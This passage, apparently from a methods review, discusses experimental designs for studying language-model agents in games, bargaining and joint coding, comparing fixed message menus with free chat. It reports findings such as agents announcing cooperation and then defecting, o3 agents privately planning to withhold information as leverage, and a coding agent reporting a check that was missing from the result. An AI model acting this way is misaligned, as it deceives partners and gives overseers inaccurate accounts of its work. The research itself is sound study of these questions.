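In another exchange, one Claude agent proposed that both choose B. Its partner proposed that both choose A and added that it would cooperate. The first agent then chose A and the second chose B, so each took the option the other had proposed. Ufeoshi and colleagues present this as a case of an agent proposing cooperation and then defecting. But both agents may have been trying to go along with their partner. If so, they failed to coordinate, and the problem began with a misread payoff table.

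Ufeoshi and colleagues are more cautious. They write that the exchanges aren't evidence of deliberate deception or of a general failure to understand the game. They selected the exchanges as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common such mistakes are. Claude also can't have misread the options every time, because it chose B about 73% of the time after apologising for defecting against a cooperator. Researchers could test the explanation by swapping the labels. If the models kept recommending A after it had become the cooperative option, they may have associated the letter A with cooperation, as in Anwar and Georgalos's game, where A was the cooperative choice.

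The fixed list of reasons didn't expose the confusion, because the Claude agent that proposed cooperating with option A gave the same reason, "repair trust", as many agents that went on to cooperate. When agents remembered an earlier round and gave this reason after defecting against a cooperator, both agents then cooperated in about 74% of cases for Claude but only 23% for Mistral Large 3. With an expanded menu of reasons like these, agents that behaved very differently would have sent the same message.

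In a second experiment, agents could also take on some of their partner's penalty when they apologised. Mistral did so in all 30 cases in which it had defected against a cooperator, but both agents then cooperated in only one. GPT-5.5 did so in 29 of 30, and both agents cooperated every time. So even an apology that included taking on part of the penalty was a poor predictor of cooperation unless one knew the model.

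### Bargaining with and without words

In bargaining, both sides usually gain from a deal but want different terms. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had models negotiate over the quantity of a product and the total payment for it. The seller makes each unit for 30 and the buyer resells it for 60, but only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. The two take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and if they don't agree, both get nothing.

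Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each negotiated with a copy of themselves. The agents could send messages with their offers in half of the 4,320 negotiations, while in the rest they could send only numbers and accept or reject each other's offers.

| | Offers and messages | Offers only |
|---|---|---|
| Reached agreement | 98.9% | 96.4% |
| Share of the possible joint profit achieved | 95.4% | 92.8% |
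| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 3.15 |

Messages helped a little, but agents rarely needed them to reach a deal. With messages, most of the lost profit came from deals on poor terms, such as an inefficient quantity, and only about a quarter came from failed negotiations.

When the agents could exchange messages, the buyer received on average 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The order was the same when the agents could send only numbers, so it must come partly from how the models choose their own offers and judge those they receive, and not only from persuasive or accommodating messages.

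The differences may still depend on language, because removing the messages didn't stop models from reasoning in words before they chose a number. The result also doesn't show which part of training produced the differences. Liang and Xu mention the training data, the reward criteria and safety tuning as possible sources. To separate them, researchers would have to start from the same base model and vary only its later training.

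Messages affected the division of profit for four of the nine models. Removing them raised the buyer's share from 42% to 51% for GPT-5-mini but shifted profit towards the seller for two of Google's models.

The numbers alone revealed some failures. The instructions told agents to reject any deal that would lose them money, yet in 19.2% of negotiations between models in the weakest tier, one side accepted such a deal. The rate was 0.6% in the middle tier and zero in the top tier. In about four in five of these deals, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. These agents often wrote confidently about strategy, so their messages could have made them seem more capable than they were.

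### When a price is an offer

If agents bargain only in free text, it can be hard to tell what they have offered. For example, a seller might write, "Bikes like this go for 300, but I might do 250 if you collected it today." The 300 describes the market, and the 250 may be an offer, a hint or a hypothetical. If software records the 250 as an offer and the seller later refuses that price, the seller appears to have broken its word.

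Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, argue that this ambiguity makes automatic evaluation impossible on a large scale. Agents in their system use separate commands to make a binding offer, respond to an offer and send a message. The software can then record every offer and acceptance exactly, while the agents can still argue, ask questions and bluff in their own words. They used the system for 15,000 negotiations among five models.

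Liang and Xu also paired formal offers with free messages, but a few errors remained, such as GPT-4o-mini entering a price per unit as the total payment. A separate field for offers lets researchers see exactly what an agent has proposed, but they still have to interpret the message beside it.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, went further by replacing one of the two bargainers with a program. In their test, TERMS-Bench, the program decides what to offer and when to accept, and GPT-5.2 only puts its decisions into words. The researchers can therefore vary the wording without affecting the program's decisions.

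Some versions of the program used wording that reflected its attitude, which could be conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. Matched versions used wording that revealed little about it. All 13 models tested did worse against the more revealing versions. Their share of the available gains fell by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points, and the fall was statistically clear for nine models. Zhang and colleagues think that warm wording led models to concede too much, while pressure made their bargaining brittle. Both versions sent messages, so this comparison shows the effect of more informative language, not of language itself.

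An experimenter who checked only whether the agents reached a deal would have missed these losses, because every model except GPT-4o-mini reached one in at least 93% of the cases where a deal was possible.

Zhang and colleagues could also tell a model the program's price limit, urgency and attitude. If the model then bargained much better, it had lacked information, and if it still bargained badly, it hadn't known how to use the information. About 98% of the gap between GPT-4o-mini's results and those of a calculated reference strategy remained, which suggests that it couldn't use the information. For Claude Opus 4.7, the gap disappeared. Reading the models' messages would not have separated the two explanations as clearly.

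### Coding agents that talked and still failed

Agents that share a goal can also fail after discussing it freely. In *CooperBench* (2026), Khatua, Zhu and colleagues asked two agents to add different features to the same program. The 652 tasks draw on 12 open-source libraries. Each agent works on its own copy of the code and can't see the other's work, but they can message each other at any time. The features are compatible, though they usually affect some of the same code. Software then merges the two copies, and the pair succeeds only if the result passes the tests for both features.

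Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the success rate of a single agent that built both features. A single agent also failed often, so the difficulty of the coding itself probably caused some of the pairs' failures. Newer models have overtaken both, so these rates may no longer be typical.

Khatua and colleagues tested five models with and without the ability to send messages. Communication made no significant difference to joint success for any of them, but for four it significantly reduced merge conflicts, in which the two agents' changes to the same code clash. The agents were evidently acting on at least some of the messages, which an experimenter who measured only success might have missed.

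Agents were better at agreeing where to work than what to build. Their messages often named files and line numbers, which helped them avoid overlapping edits. In one failed task, two agents divided up the lines but never discussed which values their code should use. Their two versions can then merge without a conflict and still produce a program that doesn't work.

When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of pairs had a merge conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. The difference appeared at nearly all levels of difficulty. But the agents chose whether to send a plan, so those that did may have been better organised anyway.

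To find the causes of failure, Khatua and colleagues read the full records of 50 failed attempts and sorted them into three groups.

| Cause | Share | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | One agent clearly explained its work, but the other carried on as if that work didn't exist |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent didn't do what it had promised, or made a promise that its partner couldn't check |
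| Communication | 26% | An agent left out important information or didn't answer a question |

These shares are rough because they come from only 50 cases. The 95% intervals are about 29% to 56% for expectation failures and about 16% to 40% for communication failures.

Expectation failures are often better described as incapacity than as miscoordination, because these agents had received the information they needed about their partner's work and didn't use it. Deliberate conflict is unlikely, since an agent that breaks its partner's code risks ruining the program that contains its own feature too.

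The commitment failures are less clear. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged program. The partner couldn't see the agent's copy of the code, so it relied on the report. Telling whether the agent never wrote the check or the check was lost in the merge requires looking at what the agent did to its files, not just at the messages.

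### What a one-shot menu would have missed

In a one-shot game, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation lead to the same action, so Anwar and Georgalos could not have studied whether players followed conditional rules in such a game, however freely they could talk. Their finding required repetition but not free language, because a menu of fixed messages in a repeated game could have included "I'll do whatever you did last time".

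Free language was essential in the apology experiment. The researchers could have put "Let's both choose A" on a menu, but they probably wouldn't have thought to add the mistaken claim that doing so was cooperative, which was the most revealing part of the message.

The differences Liang and Xu found between providers also appeared in exchanges of numbers, so revealing them required neither long conversations nor free text. A single take-it-or-leave-it offer might have revealed some of them, although it couldn't have shown how long the agents haggled. In CooperBench, a menu of fixed messages could have let agents reserve files and lines of code. A menu for design decisions would have been much harder to write, because agents discover many of those decisions only as they work.

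Some behaviour remains ambiguous even when every message is recorded. In 30 cases in the second apology experiment, a Mistral agent had cooperated and its partner had defected. Each time, the Mistral agent wrote that it regretted its choice and wanted to rebuild trust, then encouraged both agents to choose A. It chose A in all 30 cases, while its partner chose B in 21. The Mistral agent may have misread the payoffs, as Claude seems to have done, or it may have been retaliating while using the polite language of an apology.

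People also follow rules that they don't put into words. Anwar and Georgalos estimated from people's choices that about 40% of those who played each other used tit-for-tat, although none had announced it. They estimated that among those who chatted with GPT-5.2 before every round, none used tit-for-tat and 40% cooperated unconditionally. They infer that people tend to reciprocate with other people but cooperate unconditionally with the AI.

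But the two strategies differ only after the partner has defected, and GPT-5.2 seldom defected first. Only 16% of the rounds in that treatment came after any defection, so the choices give little information about how most participants would have responded to one. Researchers could make GPT-5.2 defect once and see who retaliates.

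## Combining a menu and chat in one test of language-model agents

In the apology experiment, free text revealed a misreading of the payoff table that a menu would have hidden. In bargaining, separate commands for offers showed clearly what each agent had proposed. An experimenter who wants both kinds of evidence can run the same game with several message formats, including one in which agents chat before they announce an action from a menu.

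### How much a message can carry

A message chosen from a menu of *k* carries at most log₂ *k* bits of information. A choice between "I will cooperate" and "I will defect" carries at most one bit, and a choice among eight messages at most three. If miscoordination, deliberate conflict and incapacity are equally likely, identifying the cause takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so one choice from a two-message menu can't always identify it. The agent's action and repeated games provide further evidence.

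These figures are only upper limits. The lists of ten numbers in Buscemi and colleagues' experiment could carry almost 100 bits, but they predicted poorly what the agents would do.

A stronger argument for chat comes from a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in 1951. Suppose each menu choice were only a summary of what the agent would have written in chat. Let *P*(*c* | *θ*) be the probability that an agent writes text *c* when the cause of failure is *θ*, and let *g*(*m* | *c*) be the probability that an agent with that text in mind picks menu message *m*. Then

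*P*(*m* | *θ*) = Σ *g*(*m* | *c*) *P*(*c* | *θ*), summed over all texts *c*.

The rule *g* is the same whatever the cause, so an experimenter could apply *g* to the chat and reproduce the menu data. Chat would then be at least as informative as the menu, whatever the experimenter wanted to find out.

The argument fails in practice because the format also changes behaviour. Brandts and Cooper's agents lied in 42% of their reports with a basic menu and in 1% with chat, so the menu reports can't have been summaries of what the agents would have written in chat. The experimenter also has to interpret the chat, which may lose information that a menu would have recorded exactly.

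### Four versions of one game

The test has four versions, or arms. The experimenter randomly assigns pairs of agents to them and keeps the model, payoffs and as much of the prompt as possible the same across all four.

| Arm | What agents can send before they act |
|---|---|
| No messages | Nothing |
| Intention menu | "I will choose A" or "I will choose B" |
| Expanded menu | The same, plus an optional fixed message such as "I'm worried that you will choose B" |
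| Chat plus announcement | A few messages in their own words, then a choice from the intention menu, which the partner sees |

In the last arm, software records the announcement separately from the conversation, much as Bergemann and colleagues kept formal offers separate from free messages. The experimenter can therefore calculate the match between announcement and action in the same way for all three arms with messages. Unlike the bargaining offers, the announcement is not binding.

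Part of Blackwell's argument still applies when the experimenter records both the chat and the announcement. Within this arm, the two together are at least as informative as the announcement alone, because the experimenter can always ignore the chat. Comparing this arm with the intention-menu arm shows whether chatting changed what the agents announced and did.

The experimenter can choose the extra message for the expanded menu by reading some trial chats, as Dugar and Shahriar did. Some pairs in the silent arm should see an irrelevant sentence, because any added text can shift a model's choice.

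An experimenter needs nearly 400 pairs per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in joint cooperation from 50% to 60%, and language models make that many sessions cheap to run. Each pair can also start without any memory of earlier games, so earlier play can't make the sessions diverge, as it did with Charness's groups of six people. But using the same prompt in every session would test only that prompt, so it is better to spread the sessions over several wordings.

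### What each cause predicts

The table describes failures with a single cause. Real failures may have more than one, and the two agents in a pair may fail for different reasons.

| Cause | Intention menu | Expanded menu | Chat plus announcement | Announcements and messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Cooperation rises, unless announcements clash or agents doubt them | Rises further if the extra message resolves the clash or doubt | At least as high as with the expanded menu | Agents usually cooperate if both have announced it |
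| Deliberate conflict | Little change | Little change | Little change, unless agents make threats or treat their promises as binding | Agents often announce cooperation and defect, even if they expect the partner to cooperate |
| Incapacity | Little or erratic change | Rises if the extra message explains the game | Rises if one agent explains the game to the other | Agents misstate the payoffs, or change their choices when labels or irrelevant text change |

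Some results would fit more than one cause. If cooperation stays low in every arm, the agents may want to defect, may not understand the game, or may distrust each other so much that no message helps. If cooperation rises only with chat, the conversation may have reassured agents who already wanted to cooperate, or it may have created an obligation, conveyed a threat or explained the rules. If agents follow their announcements more often but don't cooperate more, they may have agreed to play safe, or they may have stopped hiding their plans to defect.

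A further condition, in which the experimenter tells an agent that its partner has already cooperated, can help with the first two results. As with Ann and Ben in the network game, this can separate fear from a wish to exploit. An agent that misreads the payoffs could choose either action, so the experimenter should also ask it what payoff each choice would give.

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, used several arms in a similar way but replaced part of the agents' behaviour with software. Ten copies of a model each held some of 100 pieces of information and needed pieces from the others to complete tasks. Agents lost nothing by sharing, and every agent had instructions to maximise the group's revenue. In one arm, software made all the requests, to test whether agents would share. In another, software answered every request truthfully, to test whether agents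 could ask for the right pieces and submit finished tasks.

The table shows the number of completed tasks as a share of what perfect play would achieve.

| Model | Agents do everything | Software makes requests | Software shares information |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |

The o3 agents could do the tasks once they had the information, so their main problem was not sharing enough. The Gemini 2.5 Flash agents shared information, but their main problem was doing the tasks once they had it. The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. Its agents answered about 95% of requests in the ordinary game, yet they completed only a third as many tasks when software made the requests as when they made their own. Automating the requests seems to have changed how the agents behaved, so the 17.2% result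 with automated requests is poor evidence of why they fell short in the ordinary game.

Even the o3 agents may not have withheld information purely by choice. A small bonus for sharing nearly tripled their output, which is consistent with a lack of motive. But output also rose by 83% when the instructions spelled out the best procedure, even though payoffs stayed the same.

### A worked example

The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose an agent announces cooperation and then defects, and the experimenter wants to know whether it was trying to exploit its partner or was afraid that the partner would defect. An agent in deliberate conflict announces cooperation and then defects with probability 0.60, and a fearful agent does so with probability 0.25. The behaviour is 0.60 / 0.25 = 2.4 times as likely under conflict. If the experimenter initially thought the two explanations equally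 likely, the probability of conflict rises from 50% to 2.4 / 3.4, or 71%.

This calculation leaves out incapacity. An agent that announced and acted at random would also announce cooperation and then defect a quarter of the time. If all three causes were equally likely at the start, the probability of conflict would rise only to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 55%.

The agent might also write in chat that it is worried about what its partner will do. A fearful agent writes this with probability 0.60 and an exploitative one with probability 0.15, so the message is four times as likely under fear. It would lower the odds of conflict rather than fear from 2.4 to 2.4 / 4 = 0.6, a probability of about 38%.

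In a large experiment, a coder, who may be a person or a language model, has to find the worries in the text. Suppose the coder detects 80% of the messages that express a worry (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of those that don't (its specificity). The probability that the coder reports a worry is then

- 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.52 for a fearful agent, and
- 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.205 for an exploitative one.

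The ratio falls from 4 to about 2.5, and the probability of conflict is 49% instead of 38%, which puts the experimenter almost back at even odds. With this coder, the chat provides about as much evidence as the broken announcement did, even though its content is much richer.

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that, among agents with the same motive, those that break their announcements are as likely to express a worry as those that don't. This may be false, because an agent that plans to defect could express a worry to excuse itself in advance. Estimating how often agents with each motive do both is safer.

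To get such estimates, an experimenter could use games in which one motive is unlikely. In a stag hunt where the safe action always gives the same payoff, an agent that cares about its own payoff can't gain by exploiting a cooperator. In a prisoner's dilemma where the agent knows that its partner has already cooperated, it has no reason to fear that the partner will defect. Agents may write differently in these games, so the estimates would be rough.

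### Option order and labels

A model may pick an option because of its letter or its place in a list. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B favoured particular letters in two-action games. The bias persisted when the order of the options changed, and it explained part of the models' poor play.

Such a habit can look like honesty, because an agent that always picks the first option will announce that option and then choose it. Its announcements will match its actions 100% of the time even if it has no plan. If the experimenter shuffles the order separately for the announcement and the action, the match falls to about 50%. An agent that always picks the letter J will still match, but if J stands for cooperation in only half of the sessions, the agent will seem to favour cooperation in those sessions and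 defection in the rest.

The experiments in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) used a procedure of this kind. Each trial drew one of six pairs of letters, such as J and F, which earlier researchers chose because they don't suggest cooperation or defection. The order of the options and the meaning of each letter could change from round to round. In a test with announcements, each letter's meaning has to stay fixed between the announcement and the choice. Otherwise an honest agent that announces J and then chooses J could appear to have broken its word.

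Randomising the order of the actions stops position bias from favouring one action on average but doesn't remove the bias, so the experimenter should also compare the results for each order. For example, if agents cooperate 76% of the time when cooperation comes first and 36% when it comes second, position alone may account for about 40% of the choices.

Changing the labels won't show whether the small models that switched actions every round were avoiding their last answer. To test that, researchers would have to change how the prompt presents earlier rounds, as Lorè and colleagues point out in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*.

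### Agents that haven't decided

If a menu offers only A and B, an undecided agent has to announce one of them. When it later picks the other, it seems to have broken a commitment, though it never had a plan.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied forced choices by asking 24 language models to compare pairs of values, such as privacy and truthfulness. When the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", they gave one of those answers in 48% to 100% of these abstract comparisons. The researchers then checked whether each model's stated ranking of 16 values agreed with its choices in detailed dilemmas.

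For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 when every question forced a choice. It rose to about 0.7 when the abstract questions allowed neutral answers and the researchers excluded them. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because few decisive answers remained.

This suggests adding "I haven't decided" to the announcement menu but not to the final choice. Announcements would then probably match actions more often, but partly because undecided agents would no longer be counted. The experimenter should therefore report how many agents chose the new option.

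The option's effect is hard to predict. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), GPT-4o appeared to value lives in some countries more than in others on a four-point scale, but equally on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. In the social bias tests in *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), however, letting models answer "Skip" rarely changed the results by more than five percentage points.

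The option can also cause errors. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, asked models whether one item ranked above another, given an incomplete set of comparisons. Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise questions it couldn't answer, but led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to pick that answer even when the comparisons settled the question.

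An experimenter can check for both problems by offering "I haven't decided" in a random half of the sessions and by including the harmony game, where an agent that understands the payoffs has little reason to be undecided. If an agent often chooses "I haven't decided" in the harmony game, the same choice in other games is weak evidence that it is really undecided.

### Answers in a fixed format

Software that records announcements automatically may require a fixed format, such as JSON or a command with set fields, and a model may reason less well when it has to use one. If only the menu arms require such a format, chat could appear to improve cooperation when the format had instead made the menu agents less capable.

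Asking for a structured format lowers accuracy much more in some models than in others. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, compared free-form answers with four structured formats on questions in mathematics, science and logic. Just asking for a format lowered the average accuracy of six open-weight models by between 1 and 7 percentage points. Three of the four closed models lost no accuracy on average when asked for a format.

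Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found much larger losses on hard mathematics problems when the prompt required a long JSON answer with many fields. Accuracy fell from 89% to 53% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 62% to 34% for GPT-4o-mini, but hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Lee and co-authors had found no loss for Haiku 4.5. The limit on answer length probably explains much of this difference, because Fan attributes most of Haiku's loss to answers that reached the limit. GPT-4o-mini's loss remained even when the limit was four times as high.

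Forcing GPT-4o-mini to answer through a command had the worst effect, cutting its accuracy from 60% to 10%. It filled in the fields without first working through the problem. When the command was optional, the model usually didn't use it, and its accuracy was 57%.

The format may do less harm in simple games. Fan found no significant loss on primary-school mathematics for any of the four models, and cites a study that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. But Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96% to 91% on competition problems, so even a strong model can be affected when the task is hard. A long conversation or a complicated payoff table might make a game hard enough for the format to matter.

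Letting models reason in plain text first and format the answer afterwards recovered 80% of the lost accuracy for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini. Agents in all four arms, including the silent one, should therefore have the same opportunity to reason in plain text before they enter a choice in the same format. Reasoning may change what agents do, just as writing a private plan may, so allowing it only in the chat arm would add another difference between the arms. Asking the agents a few questions about the payoffs, with answers in the required format, would show whether they can still work out the game.

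### Coding the chat

The separate announcement needs no coding, but the worries, threats, reasons and misunderstandings in the chat must be coded. Even people often disagree about such categories. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) examined how sixty language models behave when a user pushes them. Its three human coders had an agreement score of 0.46 before anyone settled their disagreements, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score later rose to 0.79, but mainly because one person had ruled on the disputed cases. The written codebook mattered more than the coders' general competence.

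Language models can do this work cheaply. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, tested 59 models on interpretive coding, and the best low-cost ones agreed with the reference labels 97% to 99% of the time. But Haman kept a label only if three leading models agreed on it, so the test probably left out many ambiguous texts. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, agreed with the labels on 4% of the hardest sarcastic posts.

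Anwar and Georgalos classified their chats with fixed rules that matched particular words and sentence patterns. Such rules always give the same result for the same text, and anyone can inspect them, but they miss worries that an agent expresses in an unexpected way.

An experimenter who knows a coder's error rates can correct the overall frequency of a type of message. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from 1978:

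true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the worked example, the coder reported a worry for 52% of fearful agents. The formula gives (0.52 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.60, which is the true share, but it can't identify which messages the coder misread. For a single agent, a worry reported by the coder is therefore still only 2.5 times as likely with fear as without it, rather than 4 times.

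The experimenter estimates the error rates by comparing the coder's labels with people's labels. Suppose people label 100 messages that express a worry and 100 that don't. If the corrected share is 30%, the 95% interval runs from about 23% to 37%, no matter how many more messages the coder reads.

A coder may also classify one model's messages more accurately than another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that does no better than guessing. When Mistral Large marked answers to biology questions as right or wrong, its quality was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. In the worse of Fiedler's two main case studies, applying the same error rates to both models reversed which one appeared more accurate. Experimenters who compare models'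 motives should therefore have people label a sample of messages from every model and estimate the coder's error rates separately for each.

### Stock phrases and stated reasons

A worry that the coder identifies correctly may still be only a stock phrase, as the Mistral agents' talk of rebuilding trust may have been in the apology experiment. Such phrases can weaken the evidence even more than coding errors do. In the worked example, suppose that half of the agents that would otherwise have expressed no worry express one out of habit. A fearful agent then expresses a worry with probability 0.80 and an exploitative agent with probability 0.575. The ratio of these probabilities drops from 4 to 1.4 even if the coder makes no mistakes. To measure the habit, the experimenter can count how often agents express a worry when they know that their partner has already cooperated. If they do so as often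 as usual, the phrase isn't evidence of fear.

More specific reasons can also be misleading. Yadav and colleagues analysed 8,807 private thoughts that their agents wrote before acting. About 39% of o3's thoughts included explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, while none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's did. This fits the o3 agents' failure to share, but Yadav and colleagues caution that models may write such reasoning to justify choices rather than to make them. Only 0.3% of GPT-4.1-mini's thoughts included plans to withhold or exploit information, but its agents still completed just 6% of the possible tasks, mostly because they handled the tasks badly.

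Sobotka and colleagues compared what models reported about hidden facts in a game, such as an opponent's strategy, with beliefs the researchers decoded from the models' internal activity. The decoded beliefs were more accurate in four of five comparisons, but the models often failed to act on either kind of belief. In the two-action games, choosing the best reply to the decoded belief would have raised the model's expected payoff about 95% of the time. Decoding shows that information is present inside a model, but not that the model uses it. Still, an agent that predicts cooperation and then defects may have failed to connect its prediction to its choice.

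Experimenters can test a stated reason more directly with language models than with people, because they can return a model to the moment before it chose. If an agent wrote that it would defect because it didn't trust its partner, the experimenter can keep the conversation the same, add reliable information that the partner has cooperated, and ask for the choice again. If the agent still defects, distrust wasn't the only thing stopping it from cooperating. If it now cooperates, the experimenter can remove the new information, delete the sentence about distrust, and ask again to see whether writing that sentence had made the agent more likely to defect.
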